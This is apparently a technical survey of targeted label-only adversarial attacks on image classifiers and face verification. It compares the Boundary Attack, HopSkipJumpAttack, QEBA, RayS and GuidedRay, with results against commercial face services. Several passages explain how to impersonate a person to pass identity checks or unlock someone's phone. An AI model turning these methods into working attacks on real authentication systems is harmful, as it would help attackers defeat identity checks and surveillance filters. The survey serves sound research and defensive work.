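Each column describes the same 50 attacks. Their success rate after 5,000 queries is 76% or 2%, depending on the threshold, and would be 100% without one.

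Swaminathan and Akgün use a relative threshold instead. An attack counts as a success if it reduces the initial distance between the original and the target image by a chosen percentage. A more distant target image therefore makes the test more lenient, even when the original and the target class are the same. For example, if the required reduction is 60%, the result must come within an L2 distance of 36 from the original when the target image is 90 away, but within 24 when the target image is 60 away. A relative threshold is useful for measuring progress, but passing it doesn't mean that the change is small. On images of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 36 is a typical change of 24 grey levels per value, which a person would easily notice.

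### Images that show both objects

Diehl and Knoll, two of Brunner's co-authors on *Guessing Smart*, argue that an image should not count as adversarial if both the original object and the target object are visible in it. If a picture shows a cat with a dalmatian faintly superimposed, "dalmatian" may not be a mistake, because ImageNet models have to choose one label even when a picture contains two things.

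One reply is to tighten the distance threshold, but how well this works depends on the distance measure. Suppose the L2 distance between the original and the target image is 80. A blend that weights the target by α and the original by 1 − α is at a distance of 80α from the original, so a threshold of 10 allows a blend with one-eighth of its weight on the dalmatian image. It also allows a small, sharp picture of the dog. A thumbnail of 20 × 20 pixels has 1,200 color values, and if each differs from the original by 0.25, the L2 distance is 0.25 × √1,200 ≈ 8.7. The thumbnail would be easy to see even though it would cover less than 1% of the image.

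An L∞ threshold of 0.05 excludes the thumbnail. If the two images differ by the full range at even one value, the threshold also limits the superimposed dog to one-twentieth strength, which would be hard to see. An L∞ threshold works better than an L2 threshold for this purpose, but a strict one also rejects some results that people would accept as unchanged.

Another reply is to require the original class to drop out of the model's top k labels. Foolbox 2.0 lets users combine criteria, so they could require "dalmatian" in first place and no "tiger cat" in the top five. This would reject a double exposure if both labels were in the top five, but it would accept one if "tiger cat" ranked lower. It would also reject a picture in which the change is invisible and "tiger cat" comes second, which is a clear case of an adversarial example. These errors arise because the criterion tests how the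 model ranks the classes and doesn't test what a person sees, which is what the objection is about.

A model that can return several labels for one image doesn't have to choose between them. If it returns "cat" and "dalmatian" for a double exposure of the two, both labels are right. A stricter attack goal would be to make the model return "dalmatian" when no dalmatian is visible, but someone still has to decide whether one is visible. The most direct test is to show people the attacked image without telling them the target class and ask what they see.

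The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust success rates at loose thresholds, but it doesn't apply to a result like the tiger cat image, which shows no trace of the dog. How much the objection matters in practice also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter and show it to people needs it to remain recognisable, and a faint dalmatian in it may do no harm. If an attacker uploads a picture to an automated identity check, there may be nobody to notice a second face in it.

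### Face verification

In face verification, the target image becomes part of the test. The system compares a submitted photograph x with a reference photograph r, such as the one a user enrolled when setting up an account, and answers "same person" or "different people". It never names anyone. The models that Dong and colleagues attacked turn each photograph into a list of features φ, compute the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles), and compare it with a threshold τ:

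same person if cos(φ(x), φ(r)) ≥ τ

In face verification, changing the reference photograph to another of the same person changes the adversarial region, because the new photograph has different features. Changing the target image to another of the same class does not affect the region in ordinary classification. The label test in face verification is also a rough form of feature matching, because the system accepts an impostor only if their features are close enough to those of the reference.

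Face recognition research calls the two goals dodging and impersonation. In a dodging attack on verification, the attacker starts with two photographs of the same person and alters one until the system classifies them as different people. In an impersonation attack, the photographs show different people, and the attacker alters one until the system classifies them as the same person. Dong and colleagues mention that dodging could be used to avoid excessive surveillance and impersonation to evade face authentication.

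When a system has only two possible answers, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. They differ in face identification, where the system compares a photograph with a gallery of known people and picks the closest match. Dodging is the untargeted goal of being identified as anyone else, and impersonation is the targeted goal of being identified as one chosen person.

### Dodging and impersonation compared

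Dong and colleagues tested dodging and impersonation on three face recognition models, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. For verification, they used 500 pairs of photographs for dodging and another 500 for impersonation from each of two public collections, LFW and MegaFace. For identification, they used a gallery of 500 people and a second photograph of each, and chose the person to impersonate at random. Their label-only attack starts from random noise for dodging and from the target image for impersonation. It then makes random changes and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original while the model still gives the desired answer.

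The table gives the average mean squared error on LFW after 10,000 queries, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Goal | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | dodging | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Verification | impersonation | 2.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Identification | dodging | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Identification | impersonation | 6.3 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

All of these changes are tiny, between about 1 and 2.4 grey levels per value. Impersonation required the larger change on every model in identification, as would be expected when one identity has to rank above 499 others, but the smaller change in verification. The MegaFace results show the same pattern.

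The rule that a targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one applies when both attacks start from the same original image and target the same classifier. The verification result is consistent with this rule because dodging and impersonation start from different image pairs, and neither adversarial region contains the other. Which is easier depends partly on the system's threshold τ, because raising it makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

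The different starting points could also have favoured impersonation, since a face is closer to another face than random noise is. But Dong and colleagues also ran PGD, a white-box attack, on CosFace, and its average error was also lower for impersonation (0.8 × 10⁻⁵) than for dodging (1.7 × 10⁻⁵). The starting images of the label-only attack therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least on CosFace.

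The experiments also show that the reference photograph and the starting photograph have separate functions. In the main impersonation tests, the attack started from the reference photograph, which a real attacker may not have. Dong and colleagues repeated the verification test starting from another photograph of the same person. After 100,000 queries, the average errors on the three models were 1.1, 0.47 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.2, 0.53 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ when the attack started from the reference photograph. The choice of starting photograph therefore made almost no difference with that many queries. They don't report the comparison for smaller budgets, where a worse starting point would probably matter more.

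### Commercial face services

Commercial systems were harder to fool. Dong and colleagues attacked a face verification service from Tencent with 10 pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which they converted to a yes or no by counting any score above 90 as the same person. Their attack reached an average mean squared error of 2.54 × 10⁻³, or about 13 grey levels per value. The Boundary Attack and the attack of Cheng and colleagues reached about 33 grey levels, and their images looked clearly different from the originals. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues failed to produce an adversarial image within 10,000 queries. These figures are rough because they come from only 10 pairs, but even the lowest error is at least 65 times larger than the errors on the three research models after the same number of queries.

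Li and colleagues tried impersonation on Face++, a MEGVII service, with one pair of photographs. The original showed a woman, and the attack started from a photograph of a man, which was also the reference. They counted a confidence above 50% as "same person". They wanted an image that people would see as the woman but Face++ would match to the man.

HopSkipJumpAttack kept the required label but made little progress towards the woman's picture, even after more than 6,000 queries. The man's eyes were higher in the frame than hers, and all the pictures that Li and colleagues show from this attack have two pairs of eyes. QEBA produced smaller and smoother changes. One pair of faces is too few to estimate a success rate, but it gives a real example of Diehl and Knoll's objection, because the face with four eyes is a successful impersonation if judged by its label.

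Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Microsoft's Azure service without a second person. They wanted the answer "no face" for the same photograph of the woman and started from a picture of a cat, which was useful only because the service found no face in it. HopSkipJumpAttack left the outlines of two cat ears behind the woman's head.

### Matching two people at once

A face verification system makes a separate yes/no decision for each reference photograph, so the rule that every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack doesn't apply.

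Suppose the feature vectors of two people are at right angles, so their similarity is 0, and the threshold τ is 0.5. A picture whose feature vector is exactly halfway between them has a similarity of cos 45° ≈ 0.71 with each, so the system would match it to both people. The picture could therefore be used for impersonation but not for dodging.

A picture that matches the target person may still match the attacker. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) studies this in transfer attacks, where the attacker creates the picture on a substitute model. It reports that most of the pictures from earlier methods that successfully impersonated someone on the victim model failed to dodge, meaning they still matched the attacker. The study doesn't establish how often this happens in label-only attacks. A picture that matches both people is good enough to unlock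 someone else's phone. An attacker who also wants to avoid being recognised has to query the system with a photograph of themselves as the reference, and accept only pictures that match the target and don't match the attacker.

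## Finding a first image in the target class

Before a label-only attack can reduce the difference from the original image, it needs a starting image that the classifier already gives a label the attacker wants. An untargeted attacker can usually find one in a few queries by trying random noise. Random noise usually doesn't work for a targeted attacker, and whether the attack succeeds can depend on finding a starting image.

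### Starting from noise

To start an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original image with random noise and increase the weight of the noise until the model's label changes. Foolbox uses the same procedure by default to start the Boundary Attack.

This procedure rarely works for a targeted attack. Suppose the attacker chooses the target class at random from the K − 1 other classes. If the model no longer assigns a noisy image to the original class, the chance that it assigns the image to the target class is 1/(K − 1), which is 1 in 9 on CIFAR-10 and 1 in 999 on ImageNet. Trying more noise helps only if the labels vary. If a model labels most noise "jellyfish", another hundred noisy images will mostly get the same label.

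Chen and colleagues start their targeted attacks from a random test image of the target class, though they warn that the search may get trapped in a poor solution when it starts from an arbitrary image of that class. Section 5.1, on the experiments, correctly gives the target-class image to the targeted attack and noise to the untargeted one, but section 4.4, on the algorithm, swaps the two by mistake.

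An untargeted attack can start from a photograph of another class, but it doesn't need one. Liu and colleagues compared several starting points on an ImageNet network by measuring how far from the original image each one crosses the decision boundary. The average L2 distance was 49.4 for Gaussian noise, 49.7 for uniform noise and 55.2 for a random image of another class. A photograph can still work better, as it did in attacks on a vision transformer that used an earlier search method, ADBA, and 500 queries. Those attacks succeeded on 76.5% of images when they started from a photograph, compared with 62.5% for uniform noise and 52.5% for Gaussian noise.

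Their own attack, from January 2026, builds its starting point from the original image. It divides the image into small blocks, measures how strongly coarse and fine patterns vary from block to block, and draws noise with the same mix of patterns. It then moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, depending on whether the noise raises or lowers that value. This starting point crosses the boundary at an average distance of 28.9, and building it requires no queries.

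Liu and colleagues give theoretical guarantees for the attack, but state them only for the untargeted goal. One theorem gives conditions under which the start, on average, points partly in the direction that raises the model's loss on the true class (a measure of how far the model is from the right answer). Moving in that direction makes the true class less likely but doesn't favour "dalmatian" over any other class.

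### RayS, a search without a second image

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches from the original image and uses neither noise nor a target image. It tries only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1. The first has +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture. The attack then flips the signs of one block of values at a time, in ever smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if it shortens the boundary distance. It first checks whether a flip can help with one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the model still gives the original class there, the attack skips the binary search and moves on to the next block.

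This works well for Chen and Gu's goal, which is only to move the image out of its true class. A strong enough brightening usually changes the label, so the attack soon has a finite distance to reduce. In the tests reported in *GuidedRay*, the untargeted RayS attack succeeded on 93.4% of 1,000 ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, at an L∞ threshold of 0.03. In the targeted tests, RayS succeeded on no ImageNet images, even with a larger threshold of 0.2.

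Chen and Gu's published algorithm suggests why. RayS changes its current direction only when it finds a shorter boundary distance, and in a targeted attack that distance stays infinite until some direction reaches the target class. Until then, every candidate is the first direction with one block flipped. Because the distance is infinite and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the submitted image is plain white apart from one block. A model is unlikely to classify any such image as a dalmatian, and the images are so alike that trying more of them adds little. On ImageNet, 1,000 candidate directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

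When there are fewer classes, RayS sometimes reaches the target class by chance. *GuidedRay* reports a separate test in which attacks had up to 10,000 queries just to find a first direction that reaches the target class. RayS found one for 41.6% of images on CIFAR-10, 13.5% on CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in 100 classes, and none on ImageNet.

### Turning a target image into a direction

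The attack in *GuidedRay*, published in September 2026, also searches through sign directions, but it uses a target image x_t to choose where to begin:

d = sign(x_t − x)

The direction is +1 wherever the target image is at least as bright as the original image x, and −1 wherever it is darker. To measure how often such a direction leads to the target class, the researchers took 5,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and checked 200 distances along each direction. For comparison, they did the same with directions derived from images of other classes.

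| Source of the signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the target class | 38.7% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Image of another class | 21.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

The target image raises the success rate by a factor of about 2 on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on ImageNet. The number of classes largely explains the difference. Because the target classes were chosen at random, multiplying the rates in the second row by the number of possible targets gives a rough count of the classes a direction passes through after leaving the original one. The count is about 2 on CIFAR-10, 4 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet. A direction therefore has a fair chance of hitting the target by accident on CIFAR-10, where it passes through two of the nine possible targets, but not on ImageNet, where it passes through five of 999.

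Even with a target image, most directions fail to reach the target class. The straight line from the original to the target image always ends in that class, but the attack moves along a different line because it uses only the signs, which show whether each value has to rise or fall but not by how much.

The four-class example used earlier shows how following the sign direction can lose the target class. The original is at (0, 0), and the attacker wants class C and has a target image at (0.5, 3). The model labels the target image C because the scores there are 0 for A, −0.5 for B, 1 for C and −1.5 for D. Both coordinates have to rise to reach it, so the sign direction is (1, 1), which raises them equally. Along that line, the label changes from A to B at (1, 1) and from B to D at (4, 4), and it is never C. The target image was in C because its second value was much larger than its first, and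 the signs don't preserve that difference.

In a real photograph, the signs keep a rough outline of where the target image is brighter or darker than the original, but lose the contrast. After each colour value has moved by 1 in the direction of its sign and been clipped to the allowed range, it is either 0 or 1. Each pixel is then one of eight pure colours, including black and white, and the model may not recognise a dalmatian in the picture.

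Sign directions are still attractive when the threshold uses the L∞ distance, because moving every value as far as the one that changes most does not increase that distance. Attacks with full access to the model often find their best L∞ solutions at points where every value has moved by the maximum allowed, and these points lie on sign directions.

Other ways of representing images can also move the target image out of the target class. The attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches through the codes of an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the code) into a picture. The generator can't reproduce the original image exactly, so the attack adds the missing detail, called the residual, to each picture it generates. Adding the original's residual to a picture of something else would distort it, so the attack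 subtracts the residual from the target image before encoding it. Sometimes the result is still outside the target class, and the attack then adjusts the code in up to about 50 gradient steps. This requires a model whose gradients the attacker can compute, which a service that returns only labels doesn't offer.

### Many candidates and one query for each

If one sign direction fails, *GuidedRay* makes another from an altered copy of the target image. It picks one of four alterations at random:

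- adding Gaussian noise
- rotating the image by any angle
- cropping it to between half and all of its size and enlarging the crop
- changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue

The altered copy doesn't have to keep the target label, because the attack submits only an image on the line that the signs define, not the copy itself.

The alterations have to be large enough to produce different directions. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers built sets of 200 directions that differed from the first direction by small, medium or large amounts. At all three sizes, individual directions reached the target class in 38% to 40% of cases. But at least one direction succeeded in 73% of the sets with small differences and in 98% of those with large differences. If the directions in a set had succeeded or failed independently, practically every set would have contained a success. The failure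 of 27% of the sets with small differences therefore shows that similar directions tend to fail together.

Checking 200 distances for every candidate would use up the budget, so the attack checks one. It moves every pixel value along the sign direction by

r = ‖x* − x‖₂ / √n

where x* is the altered copy and n is the number of pixel values. This is the root-mean-square difference between the two images. If half the values differ by 0.1 and the other half by 0.5, for example, the test moves all of them by about 0.36. The test image is then as far from the original as the altered copy is, measured by L2 distance. If the model gives it the target label, the attack accepts the direction, finds the boundary distance by binary search, and continues with the block flips of RayS. Otherwise it discards the direction, even though the line might enter the target class at another distance.

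The figures for this test are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. *GuidedRay* reports that 42.7% of directions from unaltered target images pass the one-query test on CIFAR-10, 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 47.2% on ImageNet. A direction that passes at one distance should almost always pass a check of 200 distances, but only 38.7%, 11.9% and 10.1% of directions passed that check. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The lower figures fit the other results better. On ImageNet, an attacker with one target image found a first direction in only 42.0% of attacks, even with up to 10,000 tests per attack.

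### Results with one target image

The main tests used 1,000 original images from each collection, each with a randomly chosen target class and one target image. RayS received no target image. The thresholds are L∞ distances, so 0.03 allows each pixel value to change by up to about 8 grey levels, and 0.2 by up to 51.

| Collection | Threshold | *GuidedRay*, 500 queries | *GuidedRay*, 5,000 queries | Best other attack, 5,000 queries | RayS, 5,000 queries |
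|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 81.0% | 69.5% (Bounce) | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% (Bounce) | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% | 40.2% | 35.5% (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 0% |

Bounce, a label-only attack from 2024, and HopSkipJumpAttack start at the target image itself, so they fail only if they can't get close enough to the original. *GuidedRay* must first find a usable direction. On ImageNet, it found one in 42.0% of attacks when it had 10,000 queries for that step alone, and the full attack succeeded in 40.2% within 5,000 queries. Most of its failures were therefore attacks that never found a direction, and the attacks that found one usually came within the threshold. An attacker who finds no direction still has the target image and could switch to HopSkipJumpAttack, but the paper doesn't test this.

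The advantage on ImageNet is larger when measured in queries. The success rate reached 30% after 1,647 queries, compared with 4,043 for HopSkipJumpAttack. But a change of up to 51 grey levels per value can be easy to see, so the ImageNet results are weak evidence about attacks that have to stay invisible.

Further tests show that the search for varied candidates matters more than the target image alone. Giving RayS the signs of the same target image as its first direction improved its success rate on CIFAR-100 only modestly and left it far behind the full attack. Replacing the full attack's orderly block flips with random ones, while keeping the candidate search, reduced success within 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. These rates were still far above those for RayS.

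### More target images

An attacker with several target images can derive candidates from all of them. On ImageNet, this nearly doubled the success rate of *GuidedRay*.

| Target images | Success within 500 queries | Success within 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 71.4% |
| 30 | 36.2% | 77.4% |

The first two extra images added almost 18 percentage points at 5,000 queries, and the last twenty added 6. Most of the gain came from finding a first direction more often. The attack found a first direction in 75.1% of cases with ten images, up from 42.0% with one image. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where success rose from 81.0% to 91.1% with ten images. On CIFAR-100, success rose from 30.4% to 49.1% with fifty images.

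The other attacks had only one target image, so these results don't show that *GuidedRay* makes better use of many target images than they would. HopSkipJumpAttack could also benefit from thirty, for example by starting from the one nearest the original image.

### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. TRADES, a variant, balances accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to small changes. *GuidedRay* includes tests on one CIFAR-10 model of each kind, with one target image and the same threshold of 0.03.

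The attack succeeded in 5.7% of cases on both defended models within 5,000 queries, down from 81.0% on the undefended model. The best other attack reached 1.3% on each. The attack therefore did better than the others but still failed in more than 94% of cases, although the researchers describe it as effective against the defended models. The paper reports only the overall success rate for these models, so it is unclear whether the attacks failed to find a first direction or found one but failed to get close enough to the original image.

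### Does a targeted attack need a target image?

Most targeted label-only attacks start from a target image. The case for saying that they have to rests on four premises:

1. A label-only attack can't reduce the change until it has an image that the model puts in the target class.
2. Failed queries don't show where such images are.
3. A search without this information is unlikely to find one by luck within the query budget.
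4. The attacker has no other way to make one.

Targeted attacks that start inside the adversarial region and move towards the original need a first image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues estimates a score from noisy copies of an image, which gives it no information unless some of the copies receive the target label.

An attacker who records only success or failure discards some information, because the classifier also returns a class label for a failed query. An attacker who wants "dalmatian" might reasonably prefer an image labelled "English setter" to one labelled "bus". None of the attacks above uses this hint, and it would be a weak one, because the label still doesn't show how to change the image to bring it closer to the target class.

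The third premise depends on the number of classes. With two classes, any image that leaves the original class is in the target class, so noise is enough. With ten, a search reaches the target class by chance surprisingly often. On CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded in 14.1% of targeted attacks within 1,000 queries without a target image. With a target image, GuidedRay reached 31.3%, but the other four attacks reached at most 10.8%. Some of those four overtook RayS with larger query budgets, so the target image helped but was not necessary. On ImageNet the premise looks sound, since RayS found no direction to the target class for any of 1,000 images in 10,000 queries each. However, that result covers only one search method, whose candidates are unusually alike.

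The fourth premise is the weakest, because the attacker may have a surrogate model of the kind used in transfer attacks. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin) uses one to make the first image of an untargeted attack. The attack computes the surrogate's gradient for the original image, changes the image in the direction that makes the true class less likely, and then runs a binary search against the victim. It keeps taking directions from the surrogate until they stop helping, then estimates them from random trials, as HopSkipJumpAttack does.

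Using a surrogate model saves many queries. If success means changing an image by at most a tenth of its own L2 norm, the attack succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries on an ImageNet network, while the best attack without a surrogate reached 11.4%. The advantage depends on the surrogate and the attacked model agreeing. When Park and colleagues used an ordinary surrogate to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they succeeded on 22.5% of images within 1,000 queries, hardly more than HopSkipJumpAttack's 22.1%.

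All their experiments are untargeted, so the results don't show that a surrogate can replace a target image. For the comparison, they started the attack of Brunner and colleagues from random noise instead of its usual target image.

In a targeted version, the attacker would change an image until the surrogate confidently labelled it "dalmatian" and then submit it to the victim. This may fail because two models often disagree about where a particular class lies. Ma and colleagues, who use surrogates to guide the later stages of an attack, point out that a direction leading to the target class in the victim may not lead there in the surrogate, in which case they have to choose a different target class for the surrogate. Similarly, other networks usually did not assign the adversarial images of Sabour and colleagues to the intended class.

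Those images had only small changes, however. The first image of a label-only attack can differ from the original by any amount, so the attacker could keep changing it until the surrogate was very confident, or create a picture of a dalmatian from scratch. A confident classification seems more likely to carry over to the victim than a marginal one, but none of these experiments measures how often it does.

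If the victim puts an image made with the surrogate in the target class, that image is itself a target image. The attacker can use it instead of the photograph of a dalmatian, but the attack still starts from an image in the target class. The claim that targeted attacks need a target image is therefore close to true by definition if any such image counts. If the claim means that the attacker must obtain a real picture of the target class beforehand, it is false for models with few classes, well supported for RayS on ImageNet, and untested for attackers with a good surrogate.

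### What a target image assumes about the attacker

To use a target image, an attacker has to find a picture that the model puts in the target class. *GuidedRay* states that this doesn't imply access to the model's training data. For a class such as "dalmatian", finding one is easy, because anyone can get a photograph online or take one.

Finding a first image is harder when pictures of the target class are scarce or private. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone with no public photographs may have no image to start from, and someone attacking a medical system may not have scans of the disease they want it to report. If a service returns only code numbers, the attacker may have to submit many pictures to learn which number belongs to which class.

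Finding a first image in the target class may be harder in practice than in experiments. Chen and colleagues took their target images from the same collection as their original images, but an attacker's own photographs may have different lighting or framing.

Papers also differ in what they count as an extra resource. *GuidedRay* excludes attacks with surrogate models from its comparison because they need resources that the other attacks don't have, but it treats target images as a normal part of a targeted attack. That seems fair when the attack needs only one photograph of a common object. Requiring thirty correctly classified images of the target class assumes more, and for a rare class those images may be harder to get than a surrogate, since pretrained image classifiers are free to download.

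## From the target image towards the original

Most targeted label-only attacks start at the target image, or where the straight line between it and the original image crosses the decision boundary. They differ in how they get closer to the original from there.

### Two target images in the four-class example

In the four-class example, the original image at (0, 0) is in class A. An attacker who wants class D might have a target image at (6, 8) or at (10, 6), both of which the classifier puts in D. Binary search on the line to each image ends at these points:

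| Target image | Distance from the original | Targeted search ends at | Untargeted search ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | (3, 4), distance 5 | (1, 1.33), distance 1.67 |
| (10, 6) | 11.66 | (6.67, 4), distance 7.78 | (1, 0.6), distance 1.17 |

The image at (6, 8) lies directly behind the corner of D's region, so the line search alone finds the nearest point of D. A search from (10, 6) stops on the lower edge of the region, and no other query on that line can improve the result, so the attacker has to leave the line and follow the edge towards the corner. For an untargeted attack, (10, 6) is the better starting point because its line leaves class A sooner.

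Because images have 150,528 pixel values, a target image is very unlikely to lie in the same direction from the original as the nearest adversarial point. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues searched along the line from the original to one random target image. The search used about 20 queries and ended at an L2 distance of about 85 from the original, or 56 grey levels per pixel value. Their full attack later brought the median distance below 5. Almost all the work of a targeted attack therefore comes after the first line search.

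### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts at the target image and repeats two moves:

1. **Sideways step.** The attack adds random noise whose length is a small fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and adjusts the result so that this distance stays the same. It queries the new image and discards it if the label is wrong.
2. **Inward step.** If the label is right, the attack moves the image towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance and queries it again. It keeps the image only if the label is still right.

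Suppose a targeted attack with target class D has reached (6.67, 4), and its sideways steps are a tenth of the distance to the original. With two pixel values, it can step sideways in only two directions. One step leads to (7.0, 3.3), which the classifier labels B, so the attack discards it. The other leads to (6.2, 4.6), which is in D. An inward step of 5% then leads to (5.9, 4.4), also in D, and reduces the distance to the original from 7.78 to 7.39. An untargeted attack there would have accepted either sideways step.

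The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the right label. A much lower share means the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, so the attack shortens them. If the share is close to half or higher, it lengthens them. It adjusts ε the same way, using the share of inward steps that succeed. The paper suggests a threshold of 25% for this share. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero, because then no inward move keeps the label.

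The targeted and untargeted versions of the algorithm differ only in how they choose the starting image and how they test whether a label meets the attack's goal. Both generate random steps in the same way and use the same rules to set the step size.

In the dalmatian-to-cat run, the picture already looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries. The run continued to about 416,000 queries, which brought the picture closer to the original without changing what it shows.

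In other runs, the change is usually still visible after 10,000 queries. Chen and colleagues ran targeted Boundary Attacks on 100 ImageNet images and found a median L2 distance of 82.9 after 5,000 queries and 40.9 after 20,000. These distances correspond to typical changes of 54 and 27 grey levels per value. A picture with that much noise can still plainly show a cat, but the noise is easy to see.

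With enough queries, the random walk gets close to what an attacker with full access can achieve. When Brendel and colleagues ran targeted tests on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the median squared change per value was 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both changes are smaller than one grey level.

### HopSkipJumpAttack

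About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways steps fail, and the attack learns nothing from them about where to go next. Chen and colleagues identify this as one source of its inefficiency. Their HopSkipJumpAttack uses the failures as well as the successes to estimate a direction. Round t has three stages:

1. **Binary search.** The attack searches the line between its current image and the original, and stops at a point x_t just inside the adversarial region.
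2. **Direction.** It adds B = 100√t tiny random changes to x_t, one at a time, and queries each result. Each answer φ is +1 if the label satisfies the goal and −1 if it doesn't.
3. **Step.** It moves from x_t in the estimated direction, deeper into the adversarial region. The first step it tries has length ‖x_t − x‖/√t, where x is the original. It halves this length until the new image has the right label.

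The next round starts with a binary search from the new image back towards the original. The estimated direction is

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

where u_b is the direction of the b-th random change, φ_b is the answer and φ̄ is the average of all the answers. A change that keeps the right label pulls v towards itself, and one that loses it pushes v away. The sum points roughly along the gradient of the margin S, which at the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary.

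Subtracting the average matters when the answers are unbalanced. On a straight edge of D's region, half the small random changes stay in D. At its corner only a quarter do, so the average, φ̄, is −0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy when the imbalance is large enough.

In the four-class example, an attack that starts from (10, 6) reaches (6.67, 4) by binary search. The edge there is horizontal, so the perpendicular points straight up. The first step has length 7.78 and leads to (6.67, 11.77), which is farther from the original. But the line from this point back to the original crosses the edge of D at (3, 5.30), which is 6.09 from the original and therefore closer than (6.67, 4).

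Most of the queries go into estimating directions. With 26 queries for each binary search on a 224 × 224 image, an attack completes about five rounds in 1,000 queries and about fifty in 25,000. The length of each random change is the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 80, that is about 0.0005, spread over the whole picture. Rounding to 256 levels would erase most changes of this size.

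The published algorithm takes the yes/no test φ as an input and has no separate branch for targeted attacks. To switch between untargeted and targeted attacks, an attacker changes only φ and the starting image. However, the targeted version needs more queries to reach a comparable distance.

HopSkipJumpAttack was a large improvement on earlier attacks for the targeted goal. On a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report these median L2 distances for targeted attacks:

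| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| Opt | 84.4 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

Their convergence proof shows that an idealised version of the attack, which uses the true gradient, approaches a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only locally the nearest to the original. The proof also assumes two classes and a smooth margin. With more classes, the margin has a crease wherever the highest-scoring class other than the target changes, as it does at the corner of D, where B and C tie.

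### QEBA's smaller search space

A hundred random directions say little about a space with 150,528 dimensions. Li and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is

c · ρ · √(B/n)

Here n is the number of dimensions from which the attack draws its random changes, ρ is the share of the true gradient's length that lies in those dimensions, and c is a constant between 2/π and 1. For B = 100 and the full space, the result is about 0.02, so the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true direction.

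Their attack, QEBA, keeps the three stages of HopSkipJumpAttack but draws the random changes from only 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total. Dividing n by 16 multiplies the square root by 4. The smaller space contained about half of the gradient's length in their experiments, so the formula's result only doubles, to about 0.04. (The paper gives about 0.06, which doesn't quite fit its formula.) Choosing 9,408 dimensions at random would bring no benefit, because they would contain only about a quarter of the gradient's length, which would cancel the factor of 4.

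Li and colleagues tried three ways to choose a better space:

- QEBA-S draws noise for a small 56 × 56 image and enlarges it smoothly, which relies on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients.
- QEBA-F uses only the low frequencies, which describe broad patterns and leave out fine detail.
- QEBA-I computes gradients on five other networks for 280,000 images and keeps the 9,408 patterns that account for most of their variation.

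QEBA-I needs models whose gradients the attacker can compute, but it did no better than the two simpler versions. An attack counted as successful if the mean squared error was at most 0.001. Within 5,000 queries, the three versions succeeded on 36% to 42% of 50 ImageNet pairs, while HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 16%. After 20,000 queries, the gap had narrowed to 96–98% against 84%. All these attacks were targeted, but the choice of space does not depend on the target image or class, and according to the paper the method should also work for untargeted attacks.

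### Tightening the allowed distance

The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues also starts from an image of the target class, but it moves towards the original by tightening a limit, ε, in stages. At each stage, every pixel value must lie within ε of its value in the original, and the attack enforces this by clipping the target image. For example, if a pixel value is 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the target image, a limit of 0.3 reduces it to 0.5. Values already within the limit don't change.

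Clipping follows a different path from blending. In the four-class example, clipping the target image (10, 6) to a limit of 6 gives (6, 6), and a limit of 5 gives (5, 5). The path leaves D at (4, 4), where the largest change to either value is 4. No image in D has a smaller L∞ distance, so clipping happens to find the best L∞ solution here, even though following the straight line from the same target image to the original gives a poor L2 result.

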